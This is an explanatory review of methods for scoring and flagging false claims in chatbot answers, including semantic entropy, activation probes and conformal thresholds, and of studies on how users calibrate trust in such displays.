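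Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of the answers varies. The software asks one question repeatedly and groups the replies by meaning, so that "1934" and "She died in 1934" count as the same answer. If *p*ᵢ is the share of replies in group *i*, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Suppose six of ten replies give 1934, three give 1936 and one gives 1935. The entropy is about 1.3 bits, which suggests that the model can't reliably give the date. If all ten replies give the same year, the entropy is zero, whether or not that year is correct.

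To use semantic entropy on a long answer, software has to turn each claim into a question. Asking about each claim separately helps because models sometimes invent facts to stay consistent with what they have already written, a tendency that *IUQ* (2026) measures. But many small claims are hard to turn into good questions. Bouchard and colleagues give the example "Katherine Ryan was an actor". The question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several correct answers, since she is also a comedian and a writer, so disagreement between replies wouldn't indicate an error.

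### Checking against documents

A scorer that retrieves documents can look for evidence outside the model. Chen and colleagues used small models trained to judge whether one text supports another. Some versions compared a claim with a whole document, and others with each of its sentences. The strictest version rejected a claim if any sentence contradicted it. On biographies, comparing claims with the whole document worked at least as well as asking a large language model for a score, and used less than a hundredth of the computing power.

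This method can catch a false date that the model would repeat every time, but not a mistake that also appears in the document. It also can't check a claim that the document doesn't cover. Chen and colleagues supplied suitable documents for every question, whereas a working chatbot has to find them.

Highlighting an answer's supporting facts might also help a language model judge it. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a prompt that makes a model highlight the facts its answer takes from the question. Six models judged 500 answers, half of them wrong, with and without the highlights. With highlights, Meta's Llama 3.2 90B recognised 60% of the wrong answers, up from 47%, but another model's rate fell from 43% to 36%. Highlights had a clearer effect on people. Among 63 students, those who saw highlights worked faster but recognised only 55% of wrong answers, compared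 with 72% for those who saw plain text.

Nguyen and colleagues also had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash mark the false parts of answers. On spatial reasoning questions without highlights, it marked something in 80% of answers, although 62% of final answers were right. Many of the marked answers must therefore have been right in the end, perhaps despite a faulty step, so a flag on one step is weak evidence about the final answer.

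### Reading the model's internal activity

As a model writes each token, it calculates thousands of intermediate numbers. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate whether the text is false. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to detect invented names, dates, citations and similar details. They had Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, label such details in long answers with the help of web searches. The simplest probe then learned a set of weights **w** and a constant *b* for the formula

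*p* = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*)

where **h** is the list of intermediate numbers for a token and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. The highest value within a name or date becomes its score. A stronger version of the probe also makes small adjustments to the language model itself.

The table shows hit rates for answers by Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model from 2024, at a false-alarm rate of 10%. "Next-token entropy" measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens.

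| Scorer | Long factual answers | Long medical answers | Short trivia answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word probability | 30% | 24% | 50% |
| Next-token entropy | 30% | 24% | 55% |
| Semantic entropy | 39% | 26% | 55% |
| Simple probe | 65% | 65% | 86% |
| Probe with adjusted model | 72% | 71% | 95% |

Probes are much better than the alternatives here, and they can score text as the model writes it. But the best one misses more than a quarter of the invented details in long answers, and Obeso and colleagues don't consider it reliable enough for practical use. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports further gains from replacing the simple formula with a small neural network.

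Errors in the labels limit how precise these figures can be. A human checker agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 details. In a test with planted errors, the labelling process found 81% of them and wrongly marked 16% of the unchanged details. Some of the probe's apparent false alarms may therefore be real errors that the labelling process missed, and some of its apparent hits may be correct details that were wrongly marked as errors.

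Probes for invented details are also poorly suited to false statements about real things. In the Curie answer, the claim that Curie shared the prize with Ernest Rutherford is false, but Rutherford was a real physicist, so no name is invented. The training labels sometimes covered such phrases, but Obeso and colleagues regard false relationships as their method's main limitation.

### What the area under the curve means

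Research on claim scorers often reports a single number, the area under the ROC curve. The curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen false claim is scored as less reliable than a randomly chosen true one. The area is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0.5 for random scores.

In the Curie example, the two false claims score 0.22 and 0.71, and the three true ones score 0.96, 0.93 and 0.41. The false claim has the lower score in five of the six possible pairs of one false and one true claim, so the area under the ROC curve is 5/6, or about 0.83.

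A reader can't act on this number because it covers every threshold, while a simple warning display uses only one. It also doesn't account for the base rate, so it doesn't give the probability that an orange phrase is false or that a plain one is true. Two scorers with the same area can have different hit rates at the threshold a developer wants to use. On the long factual answers in the table above, word probability, next-token entropy and semantic entropy all had an area of 0.71, but semantic entropy detected 39% of the invented details and the other two detected 30%.

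The best scorers in Bouchard and colleagues' study had areas of 0.73–0.80 on biographies, depending on the model. Scorers that turned claims into questions reached only 0.62–0.65. Bouchard and colleagues don't give hit rates at a fixed false-alarm rate, but one of their results allows a rough estimate. Removing the lower-scoring half of the claims from Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies raised the share that were true from 72% to about 90%. Out of 1,000 claims, the removed half would contain about 230 of the 280 false claims and 270 of the 720 true ones. A display that coloured those claims would mark half the text, with a hit rate of about 82% and a false-alarm rate of about 38%.

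An area calculated across many answers can also overstate how useful a scorer is to a reader with one answer on the screen. The scorer may give high scores to everything in an easy answer and low scores to everything in a hard one, without separating true from false claims within either. SALT, the set of tests in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, also measures performance within a single answer, where the area for the smallest units, such as one number in a table, was between 0.45 and 0.7 for many models. SALT uses tasks with one exact solution, such as multiplying matrices, so biographies might give different results.

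### Errors that a model repeats

Errors that a model makes every time are especially hard to detect. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked four fairly small models trivia and science questions. They drew 15 extra replies to each question and called an error self-consistent if every reply gave the same wrong answer. They measured how well each method distinguished correct answers from self-consistent errors, and from errors that varied between replies. The table shows the range of areas under the curve across models and question sets.

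| Scorer | Errors that varied | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Word probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe plus a second model's probe | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy was the best of the first three methods at detecting errors that varied across samples, but it did no better than chance on errors that were repeated. By design, it gives a repeated falsehood the same score as a well-known fact. Probes were also less accurate on repeated errors, but they remained useful.

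Adding a probe on a second model helped because the models' consistent errors often differed. When one model in Tan and colleagues' study consistently gave the same wrong answer to a question, a larger model from another company consistently gave that same answer only 9.6% of the time. Kim and colleagues found that models shared wrong answers far more often, but they counted only questions that both models got wrong, whereas Tan and colleagues also counted questions that the second model got right or answered inconsistently.

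### Whether scores carry over

Developers measure a scorer on one set of answers, but readers then use it on others, where its error rates may differ.

Changing the topic affects some scorers more than others. Bouchard and colleagues' best areas under the curve fell from 0.73–0.80 on biographies to 0.67–0.72 on chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Obeso and colleagues' best probe did almost as well on medical answers as on general ones, although its long training answers came from other prompts. Its hit rates of 72% and 71% are for a false-alarm rate of exactly 10%, and reaching that rate may require a different threshold for each topic. The probe therefore still ranks details well on a new topic, but a fixed threshold might not produce the same error rates.

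A probe's accuracy also depends on the length of the answers it was trained on. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on long answers did nearly as well on short ones as probes trained on short answers, losing less than 0.05 in area under the curve. Probes trained on short answers lost about 0.10 on long ones. Good results on trivia questions, which have short answers, are therefore weak evidence that a scorer will work on a page of text.

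Probes worked fairly well on text from other models, usually losing only 0.02–0.04 in area under the curve. But every probe did worse on text from larger models than from smaller ones. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a larger model's text may include true facts that the smaller model behind the probe hasn't learned.

The scores can also be poorly calibrated. For most of the claim scorers in Bouchard and colleagues' study, scores differed from the share of claims that were true by more than ten percentage points on average. Developers can correct scores with labelled examples, but in the SALT tests the correction that gave the best calibration made the scores worse at ranking claims, so it could make the displayed percentages more accurate but the errors harder to find.

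### Conformal factuality

Conformal factuality methods choose a threshold that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Rubin-Toles and colleagues' software for mathematical reasoning is one example. In the basic version that Chen and colleagues describe, a developer collects answers to *n* questions, labels their claims as true or false, and then:

1. finds, for each answer, the lowest threshold that would remove every false claim;
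2. sorts these *n* thresholds from lowest to highest;
3. chooses the one in position *k*, where *k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and α is the acceptable share of answers with an error; and
4. removes every claim in a new answer whose score is not above that threshold.

Suppose a developer has nine labelled answers and wants at least 80% of new answers to contain no false claims. Then *k* = 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the developer uses the eighth-lowest threshold. If that threshold is 0.75, the claims about her birth and the prize stay in the Curie answer, and the other three are removed, including the true one about her notebooks.

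A display could flag these claims instead of deleting them. The guarantee would then be that at least 80% of answers have no errors in their unmarked text. This addresses the critics' main worry more directly than any other method here, but it would flag many claims. Chen and colleagues found that at strict settings the software often removed every claim, and an empty answer counts as error-free.

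The guarantee holds only on average across questions. If half of all questions are about a familiar topic and half about an obscure one, the software could meet an 80% target with 95% of answers error-free on the familiar topic and only 65% on the obscure one. A reader asking about the obscure topic would then find errors in 35% of answers, although the target implies at most 20%.

The guarantee also requires new questions and answers to resemble the labelled ones. Formally, the cases must be exchangeable, which roughly means that the new case could have come from anywhere in the original set. Chen and colleagues broke this condition by applying thresholds chosen from GPT-4's claims to a different model's answers. The share of error-free answers could then fall below the target, especially in mathematics.

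They also replaced some true claims with plausible false ones, and the share of error-free answers dropped sharply. Adding enough false claims to the labelled set brought the share back to the target but left many more answers empty. To use this fix, a developer would also have to know in advance how common errors will be.

Even a change in how a company runs the same model can break the guarantee. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested eight small models on multiple-choice questions. They used a related method that returns a set of options, which should include the right one 90% of the time. They varied the temperature, which controls how evenly the model spreads its probabilities, and the precision of the model's stored numbers, which companies often reduce to save memory. When the threshold came from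 the same settings, the set included the right answer 90.2% of the time. With thresholds from other settings, that rate fell to 63.9% on average and 50.8% in the worst mismatches.

The models and questions stayed the same, so a reader would have seen no sign that anything had changed. Other combinations of settings did less harm, and some answer sets included the right answer more often than guaranteed. Using the strictest threshold from all the settings restores the guarantee, but only for settings the developer has tested. Multiple-choice questions are simpler than free text, but a claim display also depends on a threshold that someone chose under particular settings.

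### When errors are rare

The base-rate formulas imply that as models improve, a smaller share of flags will be right unless scorers improve too. The better scorer in the critics' example has a 70% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, which comes close to Obeso and colleagues' best result on long answers. The table shows how that scorer would perform on 1,000 claims at different base rates.

| False claims | False claims flagged | True claims flagged | Share of flags that are right | Share of unmarked claims that are false |
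|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 210 | 70 | 75% | 12.5% |
| 100 | 70 | 90 | 44% | 3.6% |
| 50 | 35 | 95 | 27% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 7 | 99 | 7% | 0.3% |

If a model makes 10 errors in 1,000 claims instead of 100, the number of flags falls only from 160 to 106, because 99 of those 106 are false alarms. Readers who find that about 14 in 15 flags are wrong may well stop checking them, which is called the cry-wolf effect.

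The flags would still help readers find errors. If a check takes three minutes, a reader who checks every flagged claim would find an error about every 45 minutes, compared with every five hours for a reader who checks claims at random. Spending 45 minutes per error could be worthwhile for a medical report but not for a casual question.

A developer could raise the share of correct flags by flagging only the least reliable claims. For half the flags to be right at a 70% hit rate, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.7%, one-fourteenth of the rate in the table. A scorer that can't achieve this would have to leave more errors unmarked to get half its flags right.

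The table is also based on the assumption that a scorer's hit rate stays the same as the model improves, which may not be true. Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer errors that varied between replies than smaller models did, but about as many self-consistent errors. In the SALT tests, models trained to reason made fewer mistakes than otherwise identical models, but their scores separated true claims from false ones less well.

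A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter for a scorer that compares repeated answers. Suppose an older model makes 100 errors in 1,000 claims, and 60 vary between replies while 40 repeat. The scorer catches 80% of the errors that vary. It flags only 10% of the repeated errors, the same rate at which it flags true claims, because it can't tell the two apart. A newer model makes the same 40 repeated errors but only 10 that vary.

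| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 100 | 50 |
| False claims flagged | 52 | 12 |
| Hit rate | 52% | 24% |
| Share of flags that are right | 37% | 11% |
| Share of unmarked claims that are false | 5.6% | 4.3% |

The newer model makes half as many errors, but its unmarked text is only slightly more reliable, because the scorer would have flagged most of the errors that disappeared. A scorer that checks claims against documents, such as an encyclopaedia, need not lose accuracy in this way, because the documents' contents don't depend on how consistent the model is.

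## Whether users can learn how often a display is wrong

A scorer's error rates can change with the topic, the length of the answer and the model's settings, while the colours on the screen look the same. To know how far to trust unmarked text, a reader has to learn how often it is wrong, from experience or from someone who has measured it.

### Learning from feedback

Schuler tested learning from experience in 125 students acting as drone operators. In each of 100 ten-second trials, they used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on target while an aid indicated whether four photographs contained a threat. Students could accept the aid's judgment without checking or switch to the photographs, which always showed whether there was a threat but took time away from the joystick. Nobody told them how reliable the aid was, but after every trial they learned whether their decision had been correct.

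Five groups of 25 used aids with different error rates. The table shows how often they blindly accepted alarms and silences in the first and last 25 trials:

| Alarms that were true | Alarms accepted blindly | Silences that were correct | Silences accepted blindly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 26%, then 6% | 96% | 47%, then 66% |
| 33% | 32%, then 18% | 92% | 42%, then 62% |
| 46% | 15%, then 29% | 87% | 17%, then 33% |
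| 57% | 30%, then 53% | 82% | 45%, then 61% |
| 67% | 34%, then 54% | 75% | 29%, then 40% |

Students in the first two groups learned to accept fewer alarms and more silences. Unlike Wiczorek and colleagues' students, they judged silence by its own record. A trust questionnaire would not have revealed this change, since the first group's average trust rating was 48 out of 100 in both the first and last quarters. Growing trust in silence had perhaps offset growing distrust of alarms.

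The learning was incomplete, however. Students lost about four points on the joystick task by looking at the photographs, and gained at most five for a correct decision about the threat. Schuler calculated that they would have scored best by never looking, but in the last quarter they still looked after 31–66% of silences, depending on the group. The last group also accepted alarms more often than silences, although its silences were more often correct.

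### Being told the error rate

People might not need to learn the error rate if they are told it. In a second experiment with the same task, Schuler gave some students the predictive values of alarms and silences as percentages (67% and 75%) and others as frequencies (for example, 40 true alarms out of 60). For comparison, Schuler reused the results of the last group in the table above, which had seen no figures.

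| Information | Alarms accepted blindly (first, third and last quarters) | Silences accepted blindly (first, third and last quarters) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33%, 48%, 55% | 28%, 35%, 42% |
| Percentages | 30%, 57%, 57% | 29%, 50%, 51% |
| Frequencies | 27%, 56%, 55% | 48%, 57%, 54% |

Students with figures settled on a way of handling alarms by the third quarter of the trials, and those without figures reached about the same level in the last quarter. Students with figures therefore needed roughly 25 fewer trials. The figures did not significantly improve total scores, and the differences in how often students accepted the absence of an alarm could be due to chance.

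Frequencies may have had a stronger effect on some students. In the last quarter, ten of the 26 students who saw frequencies accepted at least 90% of silences blindly, compared with five of those who saw percentages and four of those who saw nothing. Schuler reports a highly significant difference, but the test adds up all four quarters and so counts each student four times. In the last quarter alone, the difference could be due to chance.

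The choice of figure seems to matter more than its format. Du, Huang and Yang (2019, *Not all information is equal*) ran a similar experiment, in which they gave each of 60 students one of three kinds of figure. Each student used two aids, one right in 74% of trials and the other in 90%. The researchers first taught each student to calculate the figure and kept explaining until the student got an example right.

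| Figure shown | Silences accepted blindly, less reliable aid | Silences accepted blindly, more reliable aid |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive values of alarms and silences | 84% | 91% |
| Share of all trials the aid got right | 47% | 80% |
| Hit rate and share of safe trials without an alarm | 38% | 60% |

Silences were correct 92% of the time with the less reliable aid and 97% with the other, so students who saw predictive values came closest to relying on silences as much as their accuracy justified. Students who saw hit rates checked far more silences and had the lowest combined scores. The kind of figure had no significant effect on trust or on how students treated alarms. Every student saw some figure, so the experiment can't show whether seeing hit rates is worse than seeing no figure.

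Hit rates are hard to use because people have to combine them with the base rate. Schuler describes a study in which 48 doctors had to do this for medical tests. They got 10% of cases right when they saw probabilities, and still only 46% when they saw frequencies.

Disclosing a system's error rate can also make people trust it more, whatever the rate is. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people who learned a target-recognition system's false-alarm rate trusted the system more, but about equally whether the rate was high or low. The system's overall reliability was the same in both cases, so equal trust may have been reasonable.

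Information about how an aid works has sometimes helped more than a confidence figure for each decision. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, high confidence made people accept more of an aid's correct advice, but also more of its wrong advice. Showing more of the basis for the advice made them better at telling the two apart. *Transparent systems, opaque results* found that instructions about simple features of the aid's algorithm improved performance, while confidence shown on each trial did not. These results give reason to doubt that the pilots' success with continually updated confidence would carry over to other tasks. They also fit Lee and See's view that people need to know how a system works as well as how well it performs.

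### What "85% confident" means to users

Disclosure helps only if people understand what a number refers to. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users, who disagreed about what it refers to. For an answer with 20 claims, "85% confident" could mean that the answer has a 15% chance of being wrong, or that three of its claims are false. If the number measures agreement with a source, an answer with a high score could still repeat the source's mistakes. Readers who take the number as proof that the answer was checked may not check it themselves.

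Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence" because percentages seemed more exact, although some found them vague without an explanation of how the system calculated them. Many also wanted sources and treated a score as a prompt to inspect the evidence. One suggested putting the doubtful parts in bold and asking readers to check them, which is a simple per-claim display.

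Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used chatbots at least monthly. Almost 95% said they verified answers some but not all of the time, and only 14 people said they always did. They most often searched online or looked at the chatbot's sources. Asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked among the least common methods. Even so, 79% thought it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about a health question, compared with 59% for everyday questions.

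The largest part of the research was an experiment with 5,151 American chatbot users. Each saw a screenshot of one answer about caring for a snake plant, calculating the acceleration of a block or taking a blood-pressure drug. The answer was correct or wrong, and the wrong plant answer recommended watering every day. Some people saw no indicator, while others saw source icons, a high or low confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), or source icons with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt.

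Among people who saw a confidence indicator, high confidence raised the average accuracy rating from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale. Correct answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so high confidence raised ratings about as much as correctness did. The effect of high confidence did not differ significantly between correct and wrong answers. The indicators' design made little difference, although trust was slightly higher with verbal labels than with percentages, which most interviewees had preferred.

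Warren and colleagues next told everyone whether the answer was correct. Among people who had seen a confidence indicator, trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was correct and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. After this one piece of feedback, the differences in trust between types of indicator disappeared.

Errors shown with high confidence reduced trust in the chatbot more than errors shown with low confidence. Averaged over correct and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points after a high-confidence indicator and 0.41 after a low-confidence one, and the gap depended on whether the answer was correct. Part of the larger fall may only reflect that trust started higher. The interviewees had expected to react strongly to confident errors, and one said that such an error would probably make them stop using AI.

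These indicators covered whole answers, so the results don't show how people would read a score on a single claim. Each participant also judged one screenshot and had no decision to make, so they may have had little reason to pay attention to the indicator.

### Errors that users never discover

Schuler's students received 100 corrections in less than 20 minutes of trials, far more than chatbot users get. In Warren and colleagues' survey, 81% of people had noticed at least one false or inaccurate answer in the previous 30 days, but most of them said this happened rarely or sometimes. These figures exclude errors that people didn't notice.

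Without feedback, people may learn nothing about a chatbot's accuracy, even when it is always wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five questions on subjects such as physics and probability with an AI assistant. For the first four questions, the assistant always argued for the right answer with some people and always for the wrong answer with others. In some of the experiments, another group's assistant was right half the time. The researchers then measured whether the assistant could persuade people on the fifth question.

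When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time and the one that had always been wrong 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers consider the two assistants equally persuasive. People also tended to rely heavily at first and cut back only after seeing evidence of mistakes. If users treat unmarked text the same way, they will accept it at first and rarely see evidence that would change their minds.

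These participants chose between two answers, and the questions were hard enough that students in a preliminary test got 47% right. People who know a subject better may catch some errors without feedback. But inexperienced users can be satisfied with work whose faults they don't recognise. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), novices used ChatGPT to make charts that averaged 2.4 design flaws each. The novices rated their satisfaction at 3.93 out of 5 and rarely checked the results.

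Users learn from errors that are easy to notice. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) collected 108 accounts of why people trusted or doubted chatbots, and the most common triggers for doubt were mathematical mistakes and invented references. Some users routinely rechecked calculations as a result. Users are less likely to notice a slightly wrong date in a fluent biography of Marie Curie, so they are less likely to learn to check dates.

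A display can make this learning more one-sided, because users who look up only the orange phrases get no feedback on the plain text. Schuler's students could learn about silences because they got feedback on those too.

### Stating how often unmarked text is wrong

Du and colleagues' results suggest that the scorer's miss rate is the wrong number to show users. The better scorer in the critics' example misses 30% of false claims, which a reader might take to mean that 30% of the unmarked text is false, when the true figure is 3.6%. Telling readers that "about 4 in every 100 unmarked claims are false" gives them the relevant probability directly and avoids the ambiguous word "confidence".

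An accurate figure might lead readers to check less. Du and colleagues' students checked the fewest silences when they knew how often silence was correct. This was sensible, because silence was nearly always correct. Readers who learn that 4% of unmarked claims are false may also decide that checking isn't worth the time, and for casual questions they would often be right.

The figure also has to apply to the answer on the screen. As in the two-topic example, an average across topics can be far from the true figure for every one of them. Separate figures would solve this only if the company had measured each topic and the software could identify a question's topic.

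### Marking text that nobody has checked

Plain text can hide two very different error rates. Suppose an answer collection contains 1,000 claims, 100 of them false, and the better scorer examines only 600, chosen without regard to whether they are true:

| | Unflagged claims | False claims among them | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examined | 504 | 18 | 3.6% |
| Never examined | 400 | 40 | 10% |
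| Both together | 904 | 58 | 6.4% |

If both groups look the same, the reader can't direct extra checks to the 400 unexamined claims, which contain more than two-thirds of the remaining errors. A grey mark or a "not checked" label would make the difference visible.

Pennycook and colleagues' headline experiment gives some reason to expect readers to understand such a label. When true headlines also carried stamps, far fewer people assumed that unstamped ones had passed a check. But the word "checked" has the problem Warren and colleagues found, because readers may take it to mean that somebody has established the truth. Labels such as "matches a source", "no matching source" and "not compared with a source" describe what the software did and imply less about whether a claim is true.

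### Linking claims to sources

A link to the relevant passage lets readers check for errors, which a score alone can't do. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested links with 308 people who answered difficult factual questions. Each person saw both correct and wrong AI answers, with and without explanations and clickable sources. Sources made people rely more on correct answers and less on wrong ones. Explanations increased reliance on both, although contradictions within an explanation made people less likely to accept a wrong answer.

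This is better evidence than a rise in trust, because sources moved reliance in the right direction for both kinds of answer. However, the links supported whole answers, and the experiment did not include flags. An earlier study that the researchers cite found that people rarely clicked on source links.

Effort is a likely reason users don't check sources. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees said they probably wouldn't check a source when in a rush. Interviewees preferred links attached to specific claims, with a short excerpt that opened inside the answer. A display could put such an excerpt under every claim, flagged or not, so that checking an unmarked one takes seconds instead of minutes. The excerpt can still mislead if the software chooses a poor source or leaves out important context.

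### Practice and spot checks

Practice could give users the feedback that ordinary use lacks. A chatbot might show new users an answer with known errors, let them decide which claims to accept, and then tell them which flags were mistaken and which errors had no flag. Jones and colleagues' results suggest that a few rounds of feedback can change how much people rely on an AI assistant. However, the unreliable assistants in their study were wrong at least half the time, which is much easier to notice than a small error rate.

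Users need more examples to learn an error rate when errors are rare. On the obscure topic, where 25% of unmarked claims are false, a user who saw 20 of them would see five errors on average and almost certainly at least one. On the familiar topic, where 3.6% are false, about half of users would see no errors in 20 claims and might conclude that unmarked text is always right. Users can therefore learn from a short exercise that a display is bad, but not how often a good one is wrong.

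Practice focused on mistakes could also make people reject a useful display. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* describes research by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people who gained experience with an aid began to underuse it, even when it performed better than they did. Continuous feedback comparing the aid's performance with their own eliminated this underuse. An exercise for chatbot users could likewise report how many errors they caught with the display and how many without it.

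Random spot checks would keep giving readers feedback after practice ends. The software could occasionally pick an unmarked claim and ask the reader to compare it with a source. The choice has to be random, because readers who check only claims that look suspicious will see a higher error rate than unmarked text has overall.

One reader can't learn a low error rate this way in a reasonable time. If a share *q* of unmarked claims are false, the chance of finding no errors in *n* random checks is

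(1 − *q*)ⁿ

If a display's error rate *q* is 5%, a reader would have to check 59 claims before the chance of finding no errors fell below 5%. At three minutes per check, the reader would need about three hours of checks without an error to conclude that the rate is probably under 5%, and would have to start again for another topic.

A company could pool many users' checks. If 1,000 random checks on one topic found that 3.6% of unmarked claims were false, the true rate would probably lie within about 1.2 percentage points of that figure. The company could publish the figure and repeat the measurement whenever it changed the model or the scorer. Some users would judge claims wrongly, so trained checkers would have to review a sample of their verdicts.

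None of these experiments tested spot checks with readers of chatbot answers. But each check may catch an error that the scorer missed, so the checks could help even before anyone has enough results to estimate an error rate.
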